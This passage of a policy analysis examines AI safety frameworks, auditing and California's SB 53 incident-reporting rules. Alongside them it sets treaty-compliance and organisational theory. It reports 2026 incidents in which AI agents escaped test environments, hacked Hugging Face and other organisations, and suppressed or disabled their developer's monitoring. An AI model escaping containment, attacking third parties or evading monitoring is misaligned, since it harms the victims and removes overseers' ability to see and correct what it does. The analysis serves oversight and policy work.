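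These remedies are harder to apply while there are few qualified assessors. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, a regulator would hesitate to ban one of them. Waiting periods would shrink the pool further, because the people who understand frontier models move between a small number of employers. Of the eighteen people in the Carnegie report's writing and advisory groups, for example, one had moved to California's emergency office by the time the report was published, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests tiered accreditation, which could let less experienced firms take on narrower work, and consortia that combine specialists from several organisations. Both would help, but training people takes time, and a rushed expansion could turn audits into the box-ticking the paper warns against.

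Companies can also object that an auditor might leak trade secrets or details useful to an attacker. This objection is easier to answer, because companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Readers of the summary would still have to trust the auditor, so the arrangements for independence are important.

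California has started to build this system. Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

### Why precise promises are easier to break

Better verification could also make frameworks worse, because a good auditor and a strict Attorney General give developers even more reason to make vague promises. The Midas Project could make its September accusation easily because OpenAI had promised something as specific as a numbered tier for each risk. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider loss-of-control risks as appropriate", nobody could have shown a breach by searching its system cards. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives developers another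 reason to write ambiguously, if ambiguity is a good defence. A court could weaken that incentive by reading an unclear clause against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts.

The incentive is limited because the maximum fine is small for a large developer, and a company that finds a promise too strict can amend it openly. Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that this option makes a violation "especially embarrassing", since a company need only choose a plan, be honest about it and change it when necessary. But amending a promise openly can be embarrassing too, and vague wording lets a company avoid both violating its promises and amending them.

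It is hard to tell whether frameworks have become vaguer since they acquired legal force, and Zhu's study of revisions offers only an indirect test. In the three explained revisions before SB 53 took effect, companies weakened or removed an average of 83 percent of the existing commitments that they materially changed, compared with 64 percent in the five afterwards. An incentive to be vague would predict a rise instead, but eight revisions are too few to establish a trend, and a commitment can become weaker without becoming vaguer. Individual cases are mixed. Microsoft relaxed a six-monthly commitment to match the legal minimum, while OpenAI introduced its numbered tiers in the document it wrote for the law.

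Minimum standards would address the incentive more directly, because a developer couldn't escape them by promising less. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In November Newsom recommended that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards, and that companies undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that these were proposals to a legislature due back on 7 December, though the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. The state would then face the Carnegie report's dilemma itself, because it would have to choose tests and thresholds for models that may change faster than the law.

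## Reporting incidents to authorities

Developers have to publish frameworks and system cards even when nothing goes wrong. SB 53 also requires them to report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but only those on a short list of serious events. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The public learned of some of these break-ins months later, and SB 53 may not have required anyone to report them.

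### Four dates

Four dates matter for an incident report: when the event happened, when the developer discovered it, when the developer told an authority, and when the public found out. They don't always come in that order. A victim may announce an attack before the developer knows that its own model was responsible. The gaps between the dates measure different things:

*detection lag = date of discovery − date of the event*

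*notification lag = date of the report to the authority − date of discovery*

*publication lag = date of public disclosure − date of discovery*

Under a 15-day reporting limit that runs from discovery, a company can comply even if it reports later than a company that misses the limit. Suppose two companies' models each break into a hospital network on 1 March. The first company notices on 1 May and tells the state on 3 May, which is within the limit. The second notices at once and tells the state on 25 March, which misses the limit even though it is more than five weeks earlier.

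SB 53's time limit for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it. This is reasonable because developers can't report incidents they don't know about, but it gives a developer with poor monitoring more time. The act addresses detection only indirectly, by requiring a large developer to describe in its framework how it identifies critical safety incidents.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

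The act's text, as AGORA reproduces it, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

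The clause on model weights leaves out most thefts. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company would not have to report it under this clause until someone was hurt. The act's whistleblower section uses a wider definition that includes thefts causing damage to property, but that definition only helps determine which employees the act protects, not what a company must report.

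The clause on catastrophic risk most naturally means that a single incident must actually cause what the act calls catastrophic harm, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Under this reading, an autonomous cyberattack that cost its victims $900 million would not qualify, nor would ten unrelated attacks that cost $200 million each, even though they would cost $2 billion in total. Property includes intangible property, so stolen data could count, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

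The clause on loss of control requires a report after a single injury, but not after ordinary property damage, however large. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes in Fortune that companies generally must report when loss of control leads to "injuries or damages", which is less precise than the statute.

Only the clause on deception covers an event that has hurt nobody. The last of its conditions, that the event demonstrate a "material" increase in risk, is the hardest to apply. The act doesn't explain how large an increase must be to count as material, or how a single episode can demonstrate one. The developer is the first to judge whether an event meets this condition, and it has the most to lose from deciding that it does.

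### The 15-day and 24-hour limits

Besides the 15-day limit for reports to the emergency office, the act sets a 24-hour limit for alerting a suitable authority when death or serious injury is imminent. But the 24-hour limit applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, and the developer learns that they plan to use the model to poison a city's water supply the next day. Nobody has been hurt yet, so on a literal reading the theft isn't a critical safety incident and neither limit applies. Almost any company would call the police anyway, but a 24-hour rule ought to cover this kind of emergency.

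The start of the 15 days can also be unclear. A developer might learn on 1 June that its model disabled a monitor, but conclude only on 20 June that this demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. It could then argue that it discovered the *critical safety incident* on 20 June. This argument is weaker under New York's 72-hour limit, which runs from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

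Staff at the emergency office may struggle to check whether a report met the deadline. The California Legislature's text requires the office's reporting system to collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't require the date the developer discovered the incident, so unless the office asks for that too, a report won't show whether the developer filed it on time. A developer that learns more later may amend its report, but doesn't have to.

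Members of the public can report incidents through the same system, so a hacked company could tell the state before the developer does. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.

### The incidents of 2026

| Developer and system reached | Event | Developer learned of it | Authority told | Public disclosure | Lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
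| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | — | 21 July | Detection 9 days from the start of the attack; publication 1 day |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June† | August† | 10 September† | — | Detection 44–74 days; notification 10–40 days |
| OpenAI: websites of two US agencies | — | — | — | Late September | Cannot be calculated |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | — | — | 30 July | 91–120 days from the earliest event to disclosure |
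| Google: outside system reached in a Gemini test | May† | — | — | September†, after a press report | 93–152 days from event to confirmation |
| Meta: outside system | — | — | — | August† | Cannot be calculated |

A dash means the date is unknown. Dates marked † are provisional, and so are the lags based on them. Where only the month is known, the ranges cover every possible day.

The dates are best established for the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage of it date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The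 Next Web dates the attack to late July, closer to the date of the announcement.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the date of Anthropic's disclosure and the month of its earliest incident. California's complaint against OpenAI partly supports the Australian case. According to IBTimes UK's summary, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*, a Swiss wire report, confirms that models from Google and Meta got into other companies' systems during tests, but gives no dates.

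### Slow to notice or slow to tell

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to conclude that its agents were responsible, but it told the public the next day. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If SB 53 had required a report, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August.

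Nine days is probably a low estimate of the detection lag, because the count starts with the attack. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other parties' resources. If so, the lag measured from the first escape would be weeks or longer. Those signs could also make the date of discovery earlier, if a court decided that a company discovers an incident when it receives a clear warning, even if no one acts on it. OpenAI has since promised to spend significantly more on intervening faster when its models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

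A quick first announcement can also be incomplete. On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's announcement, Reuters reported that the agent had compromised a customer of a second company, Modal (Branch, 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*). The delay before a first announcement is therefore a poor measure of when the public had the whole story.

If the provisional dates in the Australian case are right, OpenAI was slow both to learn that a model had accessed the portal, which took at least six weeks, and to tell the government, which took at least ten more days. The two stages took 84 days in all. California's reporting duty doesn't extend to notifying Australia, but OpenAI would have met a 15-day limit like California's only if it had learned of the access on or after 26 August. It would have missed a 72-hour limit whichever day in August it found out.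 Some of the delay may have gone into establishing what the model had done. Because such work takes time, a short first notice followed by a fuller report is often better than a single complete one.

Without knowing when Anthropic and Google discovered their incidents, outsiders cannot tell how much of each delay came before discovery and how much came after. Anthropic might have found the April break-in only in late July, while reviewing old tests, and disclosed it within days, or it might have known for three months. The public would see the same dates in both cases, but the first would call for better monitoring and the second for a stricter reporting rule. Google's delay might have been longer without journalists, because it ended when the company confirmed a press report.

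### Whether the law covered the Hugging Face attack

The attack wasn't exempt from SB 53 just because OpenAI was testing the models. OpenAI was evaluating two models, one of which it had not released, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The duty to report incidents covers any frontier model, including one in internal use, whereas the duty to publish a transparency report depends on deployment. A model early in its training might not qualify as a frontier model, because it might not yet have passed 10^26 operations.

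The harm requirements are the main obstacle. None of the accounts describes a death or injury, so the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control don't apply. The models carried out a cyberattack autonomously and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the acts listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. But there is no sign that the attack caused $1 billion in damage, so the clause on catastrophic harm doesn't apply either.

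The remaining question, deception, is less certain. OpenAI could argue that escaping from a test environment isn't the same as deceiving the people who run it. Any deception of Hugging Face would be irrelevant, because the clause concerns only deception of the developer. The state could answer that the agents coordinated through channels OpenAI hadn't approved and that, as the complaint alleges, OpenAI's models in general try to deceive their monitors. The state would still have to tie that general behaviour to this attack.

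The exception for tests probably wouldn't help OpenAI much, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. The dispute would then be about whether the attack demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents attacking a company for two and a half days without anyone at OpenAI noticing is decent evidence that it did. OpenAI could reply that the attack exposed a weak test environment and came nowhere near killing 50 people.

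Politico concluded that the attack fell outside the state's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reached the same conclusion and reported that Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, called this a mistake. Politico and Pho are clearly right about three of the four clauses and probably right about the fourth, on deception, but no court has decided the question.

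A less famous incident may fit the deception clause better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' account of the state's lawsuit. This is much closer to subverting a developer's monitoring than attacking another company is, and because the agents were in use, OpenAI would find it harder to invoke the exception for tests. It would still have had to decide whether the risk had materially increased. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't find out whether OpenAI filed one.

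### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation. It proposed that developers monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

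The proposal would fix the two main weaknesses that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Developers would have to look for incidents, so they could no longer avoid a reporting deadline by failing to notice them. An incident would count because of what the model did to someone's security, even if nobody died. The word "could" in the proposal would also cover a break-in that the victim stopped in time.

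But the definition is narrow. It requires a third party, so it would not cover the agents that suppressed OpenAI's own monitoring, or the case in the complaint where agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. It also would not cover a model that used another company's computers without permission but couldn't reach anything confidential. A legislature that adopted the proposal would do well to add serious breaches of a developer's own controls, without requiring them to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

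Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells systems for controlling AI, told Fortune that the proposal could protect OpenAI from competition, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. A large company can absorb the cost of monitoring and extra staff more easily than a start-up can. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules a year earlier. Lawmakers could spare small developers this cost by limiting the monitoring duty to large ones, as they did with frameworks, but a small developer's dangerous model might then go unwatched. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request, although he found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny". He said the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

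OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. OpenAI didn't say whether it would monitor its models during training if the changes failed.

OpenAI went further than the law on disclosure. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents, promising to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. This is a much lower threshold for disclosure than SB 53's, but it is a promise about what OpenAI will publish and carries no deadline from the state. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving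 its AI models*. SB 53 probably would not have required that disclosure.

### California's investigation

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. On 1 October his office said it had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena the day before, as part of a broader inquiry into security incidents involving the company's models. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information and had already notified affected organisations and published its findings.

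Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that the Federal Trade Commission was also conducting an industry-wide probe, and that Iowa's attorney general was leading a coalition from 15 states that sought information from OpenAI about the attack. With a subpoena, the state can demand records about any relevant event, even one that doesn't meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. But a subpoena comes late, and Bonta's office served this one more than eleven weeks after the attack began.

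The state and OpenAI disagree about how much the company then disclosed. In the lawsuit it filed on 16 November, the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit appeared to single it out for something every major AI lab had found.

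He has a point about the rest of the industry, since Anthropic, Google and Meta also had incidents. But the state's case also relies on allegations specific to OpenAI, such as the missed warnings and the company's assurances that it monitored its tests closely. OpenAI's publications don't settle the subpoena dispute either, because a company can describe its worst incident in detail and still withhold a list of the others.

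OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls these "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK notes that the figure is self-reported and doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some incidents may have lasted only minutes and stayed inside OpenAI's systems. Without dates and descriptions, nobody can work out how quickly OpenAI noticed the incidents or how many affected anyone else.

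From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first report could leave out all 80 of OpenAI's losses of control even if OpenAI has complied fully with the reporting duty, because each would count as a critical safety incident only if it injured someone, caused catastrophic harm or met the test for deception.

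## Why cooperative developers fall short

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an act the Midas Project had accused it in February of breaking and accused it of breaking again in September. Most developers that miss reporting duties are not openly hostile to them. They have signed voluntary commitments, publish long documents and let government testers try their models, yet they leave out a required item or post a model's card weeks late. Such a company may have been unable to do better, or it may have preferred not to. Clearer wording, more time and technical help can help a company that was unable to comply, but they do little about one that gains from silence. Scholars of international law have long debated the same question about treaties, which states also join voluntarily and cannot easily be forced to keep.

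### The dispute over treaties

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that no one can measure how often states keep their agreements overall. For example, they see no way to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They instead adopt the working assumption that states tend to comply, and give three reasons why it is plausible. Officials can't reassess the pros and cons of a rule every time it applies, so they follow it by default. States help write the treaties they join and can stay out of those that don't suit them. Officials, like most people, also feel some obligation to obey the law.

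If so, most shortfalls have a cause other than a decision to cheat. Treaty language is often ambiguous, because negotiators can't foresee every case and sometimes cover a disagreement with a phrase that each side can read its own way. Some states lack the staff, money or expertise to do what they promised. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of the members had fully reported their annual use, as required. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't comply without technical help. Large changes also take time, so a state checked soon after signing may still be partway to compliance.

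Chayes and Chayes also doubt that strict compliance is the right standard. Treaty partners tolerate lapses that don't threaten the main bargain, just as American police forces generally tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit. A missed report is usually a lapse of this kind, and Chayes and Chayes attribute it to low priority or a weak bureaucracy. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

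Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that states generally comply with treaties but dispute that enforcement therefore hardly matters. States choose the treaties by which others will judge them, and rarely bother to negotiate ones they expect to break. They compare this to a school district that cuts orchestra rehearsals. A board member who supports the cuts finds that the district's orchestras make no more mistakes at concerts than those in a district that kept rehearsals, and she concludes that rehearsing is useless, though her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

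Downs and colleagues use the term *depth of cooperation* for how far an agreement requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. Suppose ten companies promise to publish a report, eight would have published one regardless, and nine do. Compliance is 90 percent, but the promise changed only one company's conduct.

They also argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In their model, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 percent, and each does best if the other cuts its tariffs while it keeps its own. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if a country that cheats can expect two periods of retaliation, but no cut above about 37 percent is stable, even if retaliation would last forever. The exact figures depend on their assumptions, but the need for stronger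 enforcement as agreements deepen does not. Good compliance with shallow agreements therefore doesn't show whether countries would comply with deep ones.

The SALT II arms treaty let each side's stock of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, and most of the emissions cuts associated with the Montreal Protocol came before ratification. Some treaty breaches also seem to have causes other than ambiguity or incapacity. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s let the United States convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the two it built were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

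The argument from Downs and colleagues has gaps. Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so estimates of how much the treaty changed its behavior are crude. Some later arms treaties produced deep cuts with little enforcement, but they discount these cases because the Soviet Union was collapsing. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

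The White House scores fit the orchestra story, since companies did best on the reports that help sell their models and much worse on safety evaluations. The argument that parties fall short because they lack capacity needs more adjustment to fit AI. A poor government may have nobody to compile its chemical statistics, whereas a developer with billions of dollars in revenue can hire someone to write a model card. The developer's limits are scientific, and even with more money, Anthropic couldn't have quickly determined whether its models had crossed a danger threshold.

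### Vague wording and duties that don't fit

Vague wording may explain some of the shortfalls, but not all of them. Careful readers do disagree about whether a company complied. Two researchers scoring the White House promises gave different answers about a quarter of the time, and OpenAI called a clause in its own framework "ambiguous" when the Midas Project accused it of a breach. But companies also miss commitments that are exact. The Seoul commitments set a firm deadline for publishing a framework, and six of the twenty signatories still had none a year later.

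Ambiguity is also a weaker excuse for departing from a company's framework than from a treaty, because several governments have to agree on a treaty's wording, while a developer writes its framework alone and can clarify it at any time. For Chayes and Chayes, ambiguity excuses a state only if it acts in good faith, but one of their cases shows that good faith alone gives outsiders little assurance. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence without breaching the treaty that restricted such tests. It set up a legal unit in the Defense Department, which conscientiously checked every test against detailed internal rules. But the rules were classified, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and the administration would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. OpenAI was more open when it defended the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, since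 it published its reading of the clause in the system card, but it too judged its own conduct by an interpretation that nobody else had agreed to.

More precise wording would help, but it has a drawback. Chayes and Chayes contrast the test ban treaty of 1963, which ran to two or three pages, with a later arms treaty the size of a telephone book. Detailed wording settles some arguments but creates loopholes, because anything missing from a long list seems to be allowed.

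A company may also fall short because a duty makes little sense for its business. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997), which applies lessons from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger to the US Forest Service, notes that people break rules they find complicated, new, unclear, irrelevant to the task or an obstacle to it. If irrelevance is the cause, failures should be concentrated among companies for which a duty has no practical meaning, and some are. Companies that mostly don't develop models had nothing to report under the White House commitment on protecting model weights, and a few of the Seoul signatories without a framework could argue that their models are too weak to need one. Google can't make that argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released without a safety report while advertising it as better than its rivals.

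### Documents that nobody owns

A system card draws on the work of people who test the model, guard its weights, design the product and give legal advice. If none of them is responsible for the whole document, scattered gaps and mistakes are likely, including some that don't benefit the company. For example, Amazon's letter to the Brennan Center didn't mention its reports on what its models can do, although publishing such reports was one of the promises it had kept best. OpenAI's website dates one system card more than a year too early. Eight of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for naming an executive in charge of risk, though a company may have such an executive without mentioning it.

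Vaughan calls the underlying problem *structural secrecy*. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her 1996 book, describes it as the way divided labour, split-up information and barriers between groups prevent anyone from seeing the whole picture. This can happen even if nobody hides anything.

On the night before the Challenger launch, thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a teleconference about whether the unusual cold made it unsafe to fly. Engineers in Utah had prepared charts arguing against a launch, but the charts contradicted each other because the engineers had divided up the work and hadn't reviewed it together. During a private break, four managers in Utah reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, an official asked whether anyone had more to say, and nobody spoke. People at the other two sites didn't know that the engineers still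 objected. The engineers didn't know that the senior decision-maker in Alabama had been listing people to call to stop the launch during the break. The presidential commission blamed managers, but Vaughan concludes that the disaster was a mistake, not misconduct, and that NASA's managers had followed every launch rule.

Structural secrecy should produce patchy omissions, with good news left out as often as bad. Zhu uses this prediction to interpret the gaps in companies' accounts of how they revised their frameworks. The people who write a changelog know which themes they meant to change, such as "less prescriptive safeguards", but may not know every commitment that changed as a result. That would explain why companies identified about a third of the material changes only by the group they belonged to. Some omissions are also hard to explain as concealment. When Anthropic rewrote its policy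 in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits to its compliance document but did not connect them to that document in its explanation. Anyone comparing the old and new policies could conclude that Anthropic had dropped these commitments, which looks worse than moving them.

A less innocent explanation is *decoupling*, in which an organisation keeps official procedures on paper but lets staff work differently. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt the policies, departments and procedures that outsiders expect because these bring legitimacy and resources, then decouple when the procedures conflict with getting the work done. This is easiest where outsiders can't readily judge the product. For example, it is hard to tell how much a school has taught its pupils, so people judge the school by its certified teachers and approved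 curriculum. AI safety is similarly hard to judge. An organisation that has decoupled has reason to keep inspection light, since a close look would expose the gap between its procedures and its practice.

Meyer and Rowan don't regard a gap between an organization's formal procedures and its actual work as fraud. Staff may sincerely believe in the procedures and work hard to get good results without following them. Likewise, a developer could have careful safety researchers and still publish a framework that doesn't describe what they do.

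If companies display their safety frameworks mainly to win trust, they should announce weakened commitments less often than strengthened ones. Companies left 70 percent of weakenings unannounced, against 52 percent of strengthenings, and Zhu concludes that this difference fits decoupling and not structural secrecy. But Zhu also allows that the people who write changelogs may simply prefer to describe what they have added. In that case, divided labour alone would favour good news, even if nobody were trying to protect the company's image. Both mechanisms are probably at work, and the public documents can't establish how much each contributes.

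### Schedules and competitors

A tight release schedule should lead to late reports more often than missing ones. Google fits this pattern, having published its safety information on Gemini 2.5 Pro in three instalments over about three months. If a company insists on publishing on release day, rushing should lead to errors instead, and xAI had to correct four results in its Grok 4.6 card within five days. A tight schedule doesn't explain why OpenAI never published a card for GPT-4.1.

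Managers may create this pressure without ordering anyone to hurry. Vaughan writes of the engineers and managers at NASA that "No one had to tell them the schedule was important; they knew." The engineers in Utah set their own deadline for the teleconference because they wanted a decision before the ground crew started fuelling the shuttle after midnight. Vaughan places much of the responsibility on senior officials who had promised Congress more launches than NASA's resources allowed. An AI company's leaders also choose the release date and decide how many people write the safety report. If they can delay a launch to finish the payment system, they can also delay it to finish the report.

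Competition makes that delay more harmful to a developer. Suppose two developers each need three more weeks to finish a safety report. Both might prefer that both wait, but each does better by releasing before its report is finished, whatever the other does. This situation has the same structure as the tariff model, and it means a developer can sincerely support a duty and still break it. It also implies that companies will tie their promises to their rivals' conduct and ask for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all included provisions about competitors in their frameworks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for coordination or regulation.

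Such calls can be self-serving, but if competition is the main obstacle, a binding rule would help even companies that want to comply, and more guidance or technical help wouldn't. Competition explains the withdrawn promises to pause better than it explains missing documents, because a pause could last for months or years, while a system card doesn't have to delay a release if staff write it as they run the tests.

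### Fear of disclosure and governments that lose interest

Developers often say that they withhold details to avoid helping attackers, but much of what they omit would be useless to an attacker. OpenAI's card for o3 gave no margin of error for its virology result, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't compare the model with human experts. Developers worried about attackers would probably omit dangerous test questions and descriptions of security systems, publish harmless facts about their tests, and give the sensitive material to governments in confidence. Anthropic and OpenAI did give British and American testers non-public versions of their safety filters.

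Legal exposure better explains some of these gaps. A lawyer worried about lawsuits would remove firm promises and statements that a plaintiff could quote, whether or not they helped an attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their voluntary safety policies separate from the frameworks they wrote to comply with the law. Cautious lawyers would advise this, though the companies may have had other reasons. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives developers reason for caution, because the Midas Project based its accusation on a rating that OpenAI had given the model as a precaution.

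Meyer and Rowan add that evaluation can itself damage an organisation's standing, because checking whether people do their jobs implies doubt that they do. A company may avoid collecting awkward evidence for this reason, but none of the developers has admitted to this motive.

Companies can also fall short because a government stops asking for reports. If companies report mainly to please a particular administration, reporting should decline across the industry when that administration leaves, while compliance with duties to other governments should continue as before. President Trump revoked the federal reporting order in January 2025, and between February and July, American companies released four prominent models with late or missing safety reports. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but four cases that critics singled out don't establish a trend, and several companies published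 their first safety frameworks in February 2025, after the change of government. Anthropic provided more direct evidence when it cited the US government's turn towards competitiveness as a reason for loosening its policy. A government can also cause companies to fall short in another country, as the Trump administration reportedly did when it asked American companies to keep unreleased models from British testers.

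### What a missed report is worth

A simple model makes the enforcement argument concrete. Let *B* be what a company gains by skipping or delaying a report, *p* the chance that someone catches it and pursues the matter, *F* the fine and *R* the cost to its reputation. Skipping the report pays if

*B > p(F + R)*

Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by not complying with a reporting duty, has a one in two chance of being caught, and would then be fined $1 million, the most that California can impose for one violation. If being caught also causes a reputational loss of *R*, the expected cost is half of $1 million plus half of *R*. This exceeds the gain only if *R* is above $19 million, so reputation has to provide at least 95 percent of the deterrent. Without a reputational loss, the fine would have to exceed $20 million.

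These numbers are illustrative, but $10 million is a plausible cost of waiting for a safety report. The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. If a new model would raise revenue by 1 percent, holding it back would cost about $1.1 million a day, which is more than California's maximum fine. Nine days of waiting would cost about $10 million.

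Europe's penalties change the result. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum fine of 3 percent would be $1.2 billion. A 1 percent chance of paying it would be an expected loss of $12 million, which would outweigh a gain of $10 million even if nobody but the regulator reacted. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though, so a company would probably expect a much smaller fine.

The single *p* also combines two different chances. The public may notice a missing report and think worse of the company even if no prosecutor acts. Let *d* be the chance that someone notices and *q* the chance that a fine follows once they have. Skipping then pays if

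*B > d(R + qF)*

Anyone can see that a system card is missing, so the chance of discovery, *d*, is close to 1. If only one such case in ten leads to a fine, the reputational loss, *R*, must exceed $9.9 million to deter the omission. A flaw in a confidential summary is much harder to detect. If the chance of discovery is one in twenty and a fine always follows, *R* must exceed $199 million. Reputation can therefore do a lot to enforce public duties but very little to enforce confidential ones, unless officials check what they receive.

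Regulators can make violations expensive without relying on fines. Downs and colleagues describe how governments tried for decades to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, while discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. From 1978 governments instead required tankers to install separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could easily check for the tanks, and a ship without the right certificate could be held in port at a cost of about $20,000 a day, far more than a typical fine. Chayes and Chayes's account could also explain part of this success, because the new rule was clearer and easier to monitor.

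New York's RAISE Act has a similar provision, a ban on operating without a current disclosure statement. But the fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, which is less than OpenAI's revenue in one second.

The model leaves out several reasons to comply. Staff who joined a company because of its safety promises may object, leave or talk to a regulator, which raises both *d* and *R*. Business customers may refuse to buy an AI model without a report, in which case the company gains nothing by skipping it. A company may also comply to avoid stricter laws, but this motive is weaker than it seems. A law prompted by one developer's breach would burden every developer, so a developer deciding whether to publish has reason to give that burden less weight.

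Reputation also penalises companies unevenly. A developer that markets itself as careful has more to lose from a missing model card than one that promised little, so the pressure is weakest on the developers that need it most. If a report is late because each team thought another was writing it, nobody weighed the costs and benefits of reporting, and a larger fine would help only if it led managers to put someone in charge.

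### Telling inability from unwillingness

Inability and unwillingness can produce the same missing report, but they should respond differently to changes in the company's situation.

| What to observe | If the company was unable | If the company was unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| It gets a template, clearer wording or more time, with the same penalties | The gap closes | The gap stays |
| Penalties rise, with the same staff and deadlines | Little changes, or the report arrives with more errors | The gap closes quickly |
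| What the report omits | Good and bad news alike | Mostly bad news |
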